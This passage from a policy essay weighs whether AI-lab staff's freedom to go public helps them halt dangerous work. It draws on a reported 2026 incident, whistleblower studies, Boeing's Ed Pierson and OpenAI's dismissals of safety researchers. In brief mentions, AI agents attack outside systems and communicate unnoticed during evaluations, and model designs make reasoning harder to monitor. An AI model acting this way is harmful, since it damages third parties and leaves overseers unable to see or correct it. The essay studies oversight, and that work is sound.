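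Coxon did not propose that Anthropic stop on its own. He told the Wall Street Journal that without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, no company could responsibly build AI that surpassed people at a wide range of tasks, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. He also accepted that his resignation alone would not slow the race, as Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports.

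Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. This is remarkable from someone in his job, but the figure is a personal estimate that outsiders can't check. It might persuade Congress to hold an inquiry, but it wouldn't help a regulator decide which training run to stop.

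The reaction was quick. In a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times, six people said AI workers were urging top executives to pause development until the technology had proper safeguards. That week, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. Senators Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley called for investigations. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes a House Democrat who wanted Congress to act "with urgency".

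The Hugging Face attack could explain both Coxon's resignation and much of the industry's response over the next four days. Coxon said that such incidents had increased his concerns, and nine people told the New York Times that employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been meeting since July to discuss what to do. One Anthropic employee wrote of Coxon's posts, "It's what we've all been saying". Altman had talked about pacing development in July, and Amodei had signed that month's letter. Amodei might have published the same essay in September even if Coxon had stayed.

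The resignation probably affected what people were willing to say. Within days, several researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly voiced similar fears, and Representative Ro Khanna called the outpouring a "wake-up call". There is much less evidence that the resignation changed what the companies did. On 30 November, almost twelve weeks after the resignation, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and that no safety or security incident had triggered the delay. It doesn't mention Coxon among his reasons.

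Google responded differently to the same warnings. Hassabis had supported Amodei's call, and about 200 Google employees had signed the July letter. Yet Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. The article is hostile to Anthropic, but the outlet has no obvious reason to invent the releases. A warning can reach every company at once, but unless a government intervenes, each company can still decide for itself whether to slow down.

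Governments hadn't yet acted in a way that bound every developer. A draft federal bill from Anthropic, which leaked in the autumn, would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, provided an independent evaluator's assessment supported the request. thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought the bill far too weak. Even if Congress passed the bill, an employee who warned the public would have to convince an evaluator, the department and a judge before the warning stopped anything.

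Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further than others in Congress and proposed a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei rejected even a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". By the end of November, the two warnings had helped start a serious argument about legislation, but no law had followed.

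### Ed Pierson and the 737 factory

Ed Pierson's experience at Boeing shows how long a danger can stay inside a company when the person who sees it can't stop the work. Pierson was a senior manager at the Renton, Washington, factory where Boeing built the 737. He testified at a House committee hearing on 11 December 2019, and his written testimony, *Statement of Edward F. Pierson* (2019), gives the dates.

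On 9 June 2018 Pierson emailed Scott Campbell, who ran the 737 programme, and recommended shutting down the production line so that the team could regroup. He thought that tired workers, late parts and schedule pressure were putting hidden defects into aircraft. He repeated the recommendation in person on 18 July, and Campbell replied, "We can't do that. I can't do that." When Pierson said that the armed forces had stopped operations over lesser safety problems, Campbell told him that the military wasn't a profit-making organisation. Pierson retired on 1 August.

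Lion Air Flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. The plane was a 737 MAX built at Renton that summer. By the dates in his statement, Pierson had sent his first email more than four and a half months before the crash, although he describes the gap as "nearly four months". That winter he wrote to Boeing's chief executive, spoke to its general counsel and wrote to its board. On 10 March 2019 a second 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed, killing 157 people. Two days later Pierson told the board that he would contact federal regulators.

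Regulators therefore heard from Pierson nine months after his first request, when both crashes had already happened. The public heard later still, on 30 October 2019, when the chairman of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2019) mentioned a manager who had implored Boeing to shut down the line, but didn't name him. The Columbian and other newspapers named Pierson that December, around the time of the hearing.

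Pierson's case gives some idea of how slowly outsiders may respond, though it can't show that a public warning would have failed, because he didn't go public before the crashes. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, interviewed him on 26 June 2019, three and a half months after he began trying to reach regulators. In August it told him that his concerns fell outside its role in the investigations. If he had gone to the board in June 2018 and waited as long, the interview would have taken place about five weeks before the Lion Air crash, though without a crash to investigate, the board might not have interviewed him at all.

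A halt might not have prevented the two crashes either. They involved flight-control software, and ABC News noted that Pierson's concerns weren't related to it. Boeing told KIRO 7 that the link he suggested between production problems and the crashes was "completely unfounded". Pierson answered that faulty sensors had fed the software wrong information, and that nobody had explained why sensors on such new aircraft failed. Even if he was right about the sensors, a halt could have fixed only production problems, and the factory would still have installed the same software.

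People with both the information and the power to act can also decide to wait. After the Lion Air crash, Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) analysts estimated that the MAX fleet could have as many as 15 more crashes over its life, according to AIAA's *FAA Administrator Dickson Testifies Before House Committee* (2019). The agency believed its emergency directive was enough, and it did not ground the aircraft until three days after the second crash. An employee who had warned the FAA that the MAX was dangerous would have told it what its own analysts already believed.

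### Which dangers need a halt

These cases suggest sorting dangers by how soon the harm will come, whether anyone can undo it, and how many companies have to stop. The table sorts five examples this way. "Weights" are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer's help.

| Danger | Time before harm | Can anyone undo it? | Who must stop? | Best response |
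|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent is attacking outside systems | Hours or days | Only partly | One company | Halt |
| A company is about to publish a dangerous model's weights | None after publication | No | One company | Halt before publication |
| A product on the company's own servers has weak safeguards | Days to months | Sometimes, if the company withdraws it early | One company | Warning if harm is months away, otherwise halt |
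| A company is neglecting its safety testing | Months or longer | Usually | One company | Warning |
| Companies are racing to build AI that improves itself | Perhaps a year or more | Possibly not | The whole industry | Warning to governments |

A public warning is usually enough when the harm is slow, the company can correct its mistake and outsiders can check the facts. OpenAI's exit agreements met all three conditions in May 2024, and press coverage was enough to make the company back down. A right to halt work would not have helped, because there was no training run or release to stop.

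Only a halt will do when the harm would arrive before outsiders could respond, as when an agent is breaking into another company's computers. Publishing weights is different because there may be weeks of notice, so an employee could try a warning first. But if the warning hasn't worked by the time the weights are published, no government order can recover every copy. Somebody needs the power to delay publication until a review is complete, even if this sometimes delays a harmless model needlessly.

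A halt at one company does much less to stop a race between companies. Coxon feared that events could be out of control by the end of 2027, which leaves time to warn governments but little time for them to legislate. If Anthropic stopped tomorrow, its competitors could continue, and Amodei says the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He called his company's six-week delay "very substantial" by that standard. The delay can still make Anthropic's next model safer and its weights harder to steal, which is a good reason for it, but it can't stop somebody else from building the system Coxon fears.

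The companies can't easily solve this by agreeing to stop together. Two people told the New York Times that the companies feared antitrust trouble if they arranged a joint break, and an American agreement wouldn't cover Chinese developers. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on its successors, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to make every developer wait 60 to 90 days. Competition may not be the only reason for the difference, but the gap suggests that a company will accept a much longer wait when its rivals have to wait too.

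## Does the possibility of going public make managers respect an internal halt?

A public warning is too slow to stop an attack that lasts two days, but the possibility of a warning might still affect what managers do inside the company. Suppose a researcher halts a training run, and her manager wants to resume it before anyone has reviewed the danger. If he overrides her, she may tell a regulator or a newspaper. He may prefer to leave the run stopped for a few days rather than risk a scandal. The backstop argument is that employees' freedom to speak outside the company gives managers a reason to respect an internal halt.

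A general version of the idea appears in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book by the economist Albert Hirschman about how people respond when a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse. They can leave, which Hirschman called exit in *Exit and voice* (2008), or they can complain and try to improve things, which he called voice. He argued that the possibility of exit can make voice much more powerful, since a firm listens more carefully to an important customer who could go elsewhere. Actually leaving can weaken voice, because a customer who has left no longer complains. Adelman, in *Listen Closely*, an essay for the book's 50th anniversary, gives the example of James Mattis, who resigned as Donald Trump's defence secretary after two years of profound disagreements. The prospect of his resignation presumably gave his objections some weight while he was in office, but he lost that leverage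 once he resigned.

AI researchers can threaten to leave too, and a company that struggles to replace them may take the threat seriously. But a resignation doesn't stop a training run if colleagues can continue it. In the backstop argument, the threat is to disclose a danger rather than to leave. Disclosure hurts the company through what outsiders do with the information, and an employee can in principle disclose without resigning.

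The comparison has a weakness, though. In a later essay on *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman wrote that he had thought exit generally required no sacrifice unless the person felt loyalty, whereas voice took time, effort and perhaps money. Disclosure is usually a far greater sacrifice for an employee than changing suppliers is for a customer. She may lose her job and unvested equity, so her manager may doubt that she would do it.

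### A simple model of the manager's choice

A small model illustrates how likely disclosure would have to be for managers to respect an internal halt. None of its figures comes from a real company.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| D | What the delay costs the company | $50 million |
| h | Probability that an override leads to an accident | 0.02 |
| H | What the accident would cost the company | $1,000 million |
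| q | Probability that an override leads to a disclosure | Unknown |
| L | What the disclosure would cost the company | $200 million |

If the manager honours the halt, the company loses D. If he overrides it, the company loses hH + qL on average. A manager who wants the lower expected cost therefore honours the halt when:

D ≤ hH + qL

In the example, the expected cost of an accident is 0.02 × $1,000 million, or $20 million. That is less than the $50 million cost of delay, so a manager who doesn't fear disclosure resumes the run. The risk of disclosure changes his mind only if it adds at least $30 million to the expected cost of an override. Since a disclosure would cost $200 million, he honours the halt if he thinks the probability q that an override will become known outside the company is at least 30/200, or 15%.

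With these figures, the threat of disclosure matters only for halts that cost between $20 million and $220 million. The manager would honour a less expensive halt even if he were certain that nobody would talk, and override a more expensive one even if he were certain that somebody would. If each day of delay cost $10 million, he would accept two days with no threat of disclosure, five days with a 15% chance of it and 22 days if it were certain. A halt that ends with a quick review is therefore much easier to protect than an open-ended one.

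Strictly speaking, q is the amount by which an override raises the probability of disclosure. If the researcher will go to the newspapers either way, honouring her halt does not protect the manager from disclosure. Suppose the probability is 25% after an override and 15% after an honoured halt. That ten-point difference adds only $20 million to the expected cost of overriding, bringing it to $40 million, so the manager resumes the run.

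### Conscience, harm to others and mistaken halts

Real managers care about more than expected cost. Some would refuse to risk other people's lives to save their company $30 million, even if no employee threatened to go public. Others may override a halt because they sincerely believe that a delay would help a less careful competitor. A manager also acts on his own estimates of h and q, which may be badly wrong. And he may fear losing his job in a scandal more than he fears the shareholders losing money.

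The model also leaves out harm that the company doesn't pay for. Suppose the accident would cost other people $4 billion on top of the company's $1 billion. The expected harm is then 0.02 × $5 billion, or $100 million, which is twice the cost of the delay, so the halt is worth it. But the manager counts only the company's $20 million and overrides the halt. A 15% chance of disclosure would lead him to the right decision, though for a selfish reason. This is the strongest case for the backstop, and it fits AI developers well because most of the harm from a cyberattack or a biological weapon would fall on people outside the company.

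But the same threat also makes managers honour halts that aren't worth their cost. If the accident would harm nobody outside the company, the expected loss is only $20 million, and a manager who accepts a $50 million delay to avoid bad publicity has made the company worse off. Even if the researcher is wrong about the danger altogether and h is zero, a 25% chance of disclosure is enough to make the manager honour the halt.

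This problem is smaller if outsiders can recognise a baseless complaint, because disclosing one would then cost the company much less than $200 million. A company that reviewed the concern properly and can explain why it resumed the run can answer a journalist better than one that ignored its researcher. The possibility of going public would work best if it made managers afraid to skip the review but left them fairly free to act on the review's result.

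### How likely is an employee to go outside?

Most employees complain to their managers first, and many try again when nothing happens. Vandekerckhove and Phillips (2017), in *Whistleblowing as a protracted process*, studied notes from 1,000 cases between August 2009 and December 2010 at Public Concern at Work, a British charity that advises whistleblowers. In 868 of the cases, the caller had already raised a concern with somebody. About 90% of first attempts were internal, compared with 72% of second attempts and 60% of third. Just over half the callers tried more than once. Powell (2021), in *The whistleblower stages model in British National Health Service Inquiries*, found that most people in official inquiries into health-service failures also reported internally first.

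The British figures give a very rough idea of q. In 158 of the 868 cases, or 18%, the last recorded recipient was a regulator or another outside body, such as the police or a professional association. That is slightly above the 15% the manager needs in the example. Some callers may have gone to an outside body after their last conversation with the charity, so the true share could be higher.

However, 29 of the 158 had gone straight to an outsider, so no manager had yet refused them anything. People who call a whistleblowing charity are also presumably more willing to go outside than their colleagues. Even among them, the press received only about 0.5% of first attempts and 0.4% of second attempts. If a manager fears only newspapers and puts the risk at 0.5%, the threat adds $1 million to the expected cost of an override. A regulator may be a more likely recipient, but a confidential report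 to a regulator usually does a company less immediate damage than a front-page story.

Famous whistleblowers, by contrast, seem mostly to have ended up going outside their organisations. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, took a random sample of 30 cases from lists compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a group that supports whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. Half the whistleblowers first reported inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their last report outside it.

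That shift results partly from how the sample was drawn, because people seldom become famous whistleblowers by complaining to their managers. Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample contains only well-known cases in which the whistleblower succeeded. It therefore leaves out the cases that matter for the backstop argument, in which a manager honours a halt because he fears a leak. Those cases produce no leak, so nobody adds the employee to a list of notable whistleblowers. The British sample has a similar gap, since people whose managers dealt with the problem had little reason to call an advice line.

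The 30 cases do show why a manager might expect an employee to stay quiet. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and at least 20% lost their jobs unfairly. (Beri and Baker give ranges where information was missing.) Fear of retaliation had discouraged reporting in at least 43% of cases, and doubt that anyone would act had discouraged it in at least 40%. These people reported anyway, so employees who said nothing were probably at least as worried. Legal protection should make disclosure more likely, but in the United States it rarely covers going directly to the press.

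### When managers override in spite of the risk

Interviews with drug-company whistleblowers provide the closest evidence on what managers do when an employee objects and a damaging disclosure is possible. In *Whistle-Blowers’ Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010) interviewed 26 of the 42 whistleblowers they identified in 17 federal fraud cases that companies settled between 2001 and 2009. Of the 26, 22 had worked for the company they reported.

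Of those 22 insiders, 18 first tried to fix the problem internally. Managers dismissed the complaints of 12 and told them to do as instructed. They told another four that the conduct was legal. One man took his complaint to the head of his department, then to an executive vice president, and eventually to the chief executive. The company demoted him, even though he had autopsy reports and an email from its chief medical officer confirming that a drug's side effect was occurring.

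Eleven of the 26 whistleblowers initially refused to take part in the conduct, which is the closest example of a halt in these studies. The schemes continued despite these refusals, and the insiders who refused said their performance began to lag behind that of colleagues, whose sales benefited from the improper marketing.

The managers had good reason to worry about disclosure. Under the False Claims Act, someone who knows of a fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and receive a share, usually 15–25%, of the money recovered. The 17 settlements ranged from $10 million to $1.4 billion. In the model's terms, L was often very large, yet the managers still overrode the objections. They may have thought disclosure unlikely, or expected the profits to exceed the penalties.

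Managers may also not have thought about a lawsuit at all. Only six of the 26 whistleblowers had specifically intended to bring this kind of lawsuit. Others sued after consulting a lawyer about something else, such as unfair treatment at work, or after relatives or friends encouraged them to. If an employee has no plan to sue, her manager is unlikely to consider a lawsuit when he makes his decision. The cases also took an average of 4.9 years from filing to closure. A manager who expects to have changed jobs by then has less reason to care about the eventual cost, however large.

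Like the famous cases, these lawsuits leave out managers who gave in. All 17 ended with the company paying, and a company that stopped the conduct after the first complaint would probably not be among them. Kesselheim and colleagues also relied on memories of events that were sometimes many years old. Their interviews show that a large potential penalty doesn't guarantee that managers will respect an internal objection, but they can't show how often such a penalty helps.

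### Does the prospect of outside reports change what companies do?

Outsiders seem to take concerns more seriously than managers do. Vandekerckhove and Phillips recorded what callers thought had happened after each attempt to raise a concern. The table gives the share of callers who either had high expectations of an investigation or said that the wrongdoing had stopped.

| Who received the concern | First attempt | Second attempt |
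|---|---|---|
| Line manager | 11% of 349 | 14% of 50 |
| Higher management | 20% of 153 | 13% of 113 |
| Internal audit, compliance or hotline | 38% of 21 | 31% of 26 |
| Regulator | 53% of 19 | 59% of 32 |
| Other outside body | 64% of 14 | 53% of 32 |

The numbers for outside recipients are small, and callers were judging investigations that had often not finished. An investigation that callers trust also falls far short of a halt. The notes give an outcome for 69 approaches to regulators across the first three attempts, and callers said the wrongdoing had stopped in only two of them. Still, the large difference between line managers and regulators gives managers a reason to worry about an employee who takes her concern further.

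Public whistleblowing can also be expensive for a company. IZA World of Labor, which summarises economic research, lists falling share prices and possible shareholder lawsuits among its consequences.

None of this shows that managers behave better before anyone goes outside, which the backstop depends on. The best evidence comes from the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 American financial law. Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work* explains that someone whose information leads the SEC to collect more than $1 million can receive 10–30% of the money. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Corporate Whistleblower Laws Deter Accounting Fraud?*, the SEC had awarded more than $111 million to 34 whistleblowers by 2016, an average of over $3 million each.

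Dodd-Frank applied to all listed American companies at almost the same time, so researchers had no obvious unaffected group for comparison. *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) instead compared companies that the law should have affected to different degrees. Some states already offered rewards for exposing accounting fraud at companies in which their pension funds had invested, so Dodd-Frank should have made less difference there than at companies whose employees could now expect a reward for the first time. Radical Compliance's *Study*, a blog post that appears to describe the same research, reports that the law reduced fraud risk by up to 22%.

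Berger and Lee think worried managers probably tightened internal controls so they could find and correct a fraud before a whistleblower reported it. This is very close to the backstop argument, because the possibility of an outside report makes managers pay more attention to internal problems.

A second study found a similar effect on a milder form of misconduct. *Do the SEC Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting?* looked at abnormal accruals, which are unusual gaps between the profits a company reports and the cash it receives. Large gaps can indicate that managers are manipulating the accounts. The gaps shrank after the reward programme began, and they shrank significantly more at American companies than at Canadian ones, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (2018). Health-care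 companies, which already faced similar whistleblower rules, showed no significant decline, which makes it more likely that the programme caused the change.

The improvement was also larger at companies with weaker internal reporting programmes. The researchers had predicted this, because employees who don't trust the internal route are more likely to go directly to the SEC. The result suggests that the threat of outside reporting can partly make up for a poor internal channel. It doesn't show that the threat makes managers listen to employees who use a good internal channel, because the researchers measured companies' accounts, not how companies responded to complaints.

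The drug-company cases are consistent with these results. A threat that reduces fraud by about a fifth leaves most of it in place, and the managers Kesselheim and colleagues heard about could be among the majority it didn't deter.

### Listening because it is useful

Managers may also respect internal complaints because they learn from them. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies whose staff used the system more tended to face fewer lawsuits and fines, and to pay less over those they did face.

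*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives figures from an earlier version of the two researchers' study, which covered more than 900 companies. They compared companies one standard deviation apart in their use of the internal reporting system, roughly the gap between an average company and a much more active one. The more active company had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits a year later and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%. More internal reporting didn't appear to bring more reports to regulators.

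Stubben and Welch conclude that the reports help managers deal with problems before they turn into lawsuits. That is plausible, but the figures are correlations. Companies that used the system actively were also older and more profitable, and companies with weaker governance used it less, so good management may explain both the reports and the lower number of lawsuits. The study doesn't distinguish managers who acted because the information was useful from those who acted because they feared a lawsuit.

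It also provides little evidence about halts. Many of the reports concerned matters such as harassment or theft, which a manager can usually investigate without stopping any work. Reading a report costs a company very little, while halting a training run may quickly cost millions of dollars, so a company could reliably answer its hotline and still override every halt.

### From accounting fraud to a training run

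Good evidence supports several parts of the backstop argument. Employees usually complain internally first, and some of those whom managers ignore go outside. Outsiders are more likely to investigate. When the law offers large rewards for reports to a powerful regulator, companies commit less accounting fraud. But none of these studies measured whether managers honoured a halt, so the claim that managers at an AI developer would honour one is an inference.

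A threat of disclosure is also unusually well suited to deterring fraud, because fraud is illegal, investigators can check the accounts, and the SEC can impose a penalty and pay the person who reported it. A researcher who thinks a lawful training run is too dangerous may be unable to point to a broken rule or expect a reward. Her best evidence may be confidential, and the experts who read it may disagree. Both q and L are therefore likely to be lower than in a fraud case. Even if the fraud result carried over in full, the threat of disclosure would prevent only about one override in five.

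About 35% of the 1,000 British cases involved workplace, public or patient safety, and safety violations made up 20% of Beri and Baker's sample. But these concerns often involved breaches of established standards, such as unsafe meat in a supermarket or too few qualified staff in a hospital. AI researchers have far fewer agreed standards to appeal to.

Ed Pierson's case at Boeing doesn't settle the question either, because he didn't tell the company he would contact regulators until after the second crash. The published accounts of OpenAI's pauses in 2026 don't mention fear of a leak as a reason for stopping. This is only weak evidence that the possibility of going public doesn't influence managers, because a manager who agreed to a halt for fear of a leak would have little incentive to admit it.

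The inference is strongest when the halt is short and the company's own safety framework clearly requires it. The company loses relatively little by waiting, and an employee can show outsiders exactly which promise her manager broke. In California, breaking that promise may also be illegal, which makes the case more like the fraud that researchers have studied. The inference is weakest when the halt is long and rests on a disputed technical judgement, because the manager can save a great deal by resuming and can find respectable experts who agree with him.

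## Can going public weaken employees' power to halt work?

A manager who fears disclosure can try to make it less likely instead of honouring a halt. He might show fewer people the test results, discourage staff from talking to outsiders, or dismiss the employee he expects to talk. These measures would also make it harder for employees to notice a danger and stop the work, so the freedom to go public could weaken the power to halt work that it was meant to protect.

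### How the threat could backfire

Employees are less able to halt work if managers, fearing leaks, let fewer of them see test results. Suppose 40 people at a company can read a new model's test results, and managers worry that one of them will talk to a newspaper. If the managers cut the list to eight, a leak becomes less likely, but so does a halt, because 32 people who might have noticed an alarming result no longer see it. OpenAI's framework already lets the company limit the summaries of test results that employees may request.

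Secrecy also hurts the company, though. Testers need to see how a model behaves, and engineers can't fix a fault they don't know about. When OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations four days before the Hugging Face attack, the leaders responsible for incidents hadn't understood that the agents were communicating. Secrecy may have had nothing to do with that, but a company that shares less will have more such misunderstandings. Companies also restrict information to protect it from spies and competitors, and would do so even if every employee promised never to speak to a journalist. Employees who gave up the right to warn might therefore get little extra access in return. The worry is most realistic for staff on other teams, whom managers can cut off without slowing the work.

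A manager may also treat a halt as the first step of a leak. An employee who stops a training run has shown that she thinks the danger is serious and is willing to act alone. If she then copies the logs to justify her decision to reviewers, she looks much like someone gathering material for a journalist. The security team might suspend her account before the review, and she would lose access to the evidence she needs for it. Colleagues who see this may decide not to call a halt themselves.

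This suspicion would usually be mistaken. Even among callers to the British whistleblowing charity, only about 0.5% of first attempts to raise a concern went to the press. An employee whose halt works also has less reason to leak, because she already has the delay she wanted. If staff called several short halts a month, managers would have little reason to see any of them as a sign of disloyalty, but the first person to call one would not have that protection.

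Calling a halt also identifies the employee who raised the concern. If a newspaper reports the same danger a month later, the company will probably question that employee first, even if the real source was a colleague who watched managers override the halt. A signed internal complaint carries the same risk. An employee who wants to be able to leak anonymously later therefore has a reason not to call a halt or sign a complaint now.

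Halting work can make an employee easier to trace if she later discloses the danger, but this is probably less of a problem if she would report to a regulator. A halt creates a dated record, and an employee who explains it in writing to a manager has also made a report. In California, SB-53 protects that report if she is a covered employee and the danger is serious enough. If the company later punishes her, the record helps show why. Anonymity would protect her less than it seems to, because the details of a disclosure often identify its source. But an employee who would go to the press has no such legal protection, and she may have to choose between stopping the work and staying hard to trace.

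### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The dispute concerned their contact with outside safety organisations and their handling of sensitive information, and none of them had called a halt to work. Even so, the dismissals are the best recent evidence of what can happen to staff whom a developer suspects of talking to outsiders.

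Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. All three had publicly criticised the pace or safety of AI development. In posts that thezvi collected, Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

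They had also campaigned inside the company on a technical question. Many AI models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and people can read it to check what a model is planning. During the summer, staff at several AI companies discussed new designs that could reason for longer while writing down fewer of the steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in a company Slack channel whose two dozen members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he gave Greenblatt a copy with company secrets removed, after OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it.

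On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI began looking for the source. A Wall Street Journal report from later in October, reprinted in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, gives the fullest account of what followed. OpenAI's security team called in several people, including the three researchers, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. They found that some of the researchers had set those messages to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called the three to separate 2 p.m. meetings and fired them.

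OpenAI said at first that the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, and it didn't link the dismissals to the contact with METR. According to KJZZ, OpenAI also said that the mishandling went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluator. It hasn't said publicly what information they mishandled, or how.

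Each researcher describes a different conversation. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only orally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that it didn't say what he had done wrong or when. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. METR had hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help analyse the agents' logs, and Korbak had messaged him on both OpenAI's internal Slack and Signal. In a post reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), Korbak said he believed the real reason was his months of warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

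Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking the company's intellectual property, which he denies. Associated Press (2026) quotes him as saying that the three lost their jobs for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

Wang's case had little to do with outside organisations. She says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. The company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked IT to remove it, but IT failed to do so. In a post on X that Financial Express quotes, she wrote that her phone's mail app mixed the two inboxes. She says she opened one sensitive message by mistake, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access. OpenAI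 later said it had no problem with the access itself, which suggests it objected to how she used it.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a four-page letter on 8 October, addressed to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied being the source of The Information's article and said it had damaged their own attempt to get companies to agree on limits to hard-to-monitor designs. They wrote that OpenAI was still developing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while the work was going on, and that Korbak had tried to follow those rules as they stood. They had heard rumours about a leaked board-level memo, but said nobody at OpenAI had ever asked them about it.

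Their recommendations were modest. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise of lasting access for outside evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, support open discussion between its researchers and outside safety experts, and set clear rules on how employees may work with outside organisations.

A research leader had already told staff on 7 October that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. In its public reply on 9 October, OpenAI said the three researchers had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what their letter described. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, forgave good-faith mistakes, and was completing contracts with outside safety assessors. The reply didn't include the rules on outside contact that the researchers had requested.

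Later in October an OpenAI spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company hadn't approved Signal for such conversations, but that using it wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak called disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denied leaking confidential information to The Information. Balesni seemed unsure what to believe, and The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes him as partly wishing it had been "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

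Both sides accept that Korbak's job included talking to METR, that he messaged Greenblatt on Signal, and that Wang opened an email meant for an executive. They disagree about whether the rules were clear, whether the three employees mishandled sensitive information, and why OpenAI dismissed them.

The public evidence doesn't settle the matter. In OpenAI's favour, it had tolerated the researchers' public criticism and was investigating what looked like a real leak. Days before the dismissals, it had also scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. But it has given outsiders nothing they could check, and the researchers say they never received a written explanation. thezvi, who is sceptical of OpenAI, accepts that a company might have good reasons but be unable to share them, whether for legal, ethical or practical reasons. OpenAI may also have found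 genuine breaches but punished them more harshly than it would have if less troublesome employees had committed them.

The dispute's effect on colleagues may not depend on who is right. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He has an obvious interest in the dispute, but his claim is plausible, because staff who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure how to avoid doing it themselves. An employee who is afraid to raise a concern is unlikely to stop a training run.

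### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers over alleged leaks before. In April 2024, it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov after an internal investigation, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner said his supposed leak was a harmless brainstorming document he had shared with three outside researchers. By his account, which thezvi summarised, he had shared it six months earlier, and the company questioned him about his views on safety and the loyalty of the Superalignment team before firing him.

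In both years OpenAI's stated reason involved sensitive information, and the people it dismissed had raised concerns internally. But Aschenbrenner says the company told him that his security memo to the board was why he was dismissed rather than warned. In 2026, OpenAI firmly denied that anyone's concerns had played a part. thezvi thinks the explanation Aschenbrenner received made OpenAI look worse, and that this may have influenced how it handled the later case. If so, the company had learned to explain less, which makes it harder for remaining staff to tell a justified dismissal from retaliation.

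### Why a company needs secrets

In his memo, Aschenbrenner complained that OpenAI didn't protect its secrets well enough, which is a valid concern at any frontier developer. If somebody steals a model's weights, the developer can't get them back. Spies may also learn a lot from conversations. Weeks before the 2026 dismissals, authorities arrested a Saudi national for allegedly bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. If a security team finds disappearing messages between an employee and an outsider, it can't check what the employee shared, and it can't assume the employee is honest, even though that may be true.

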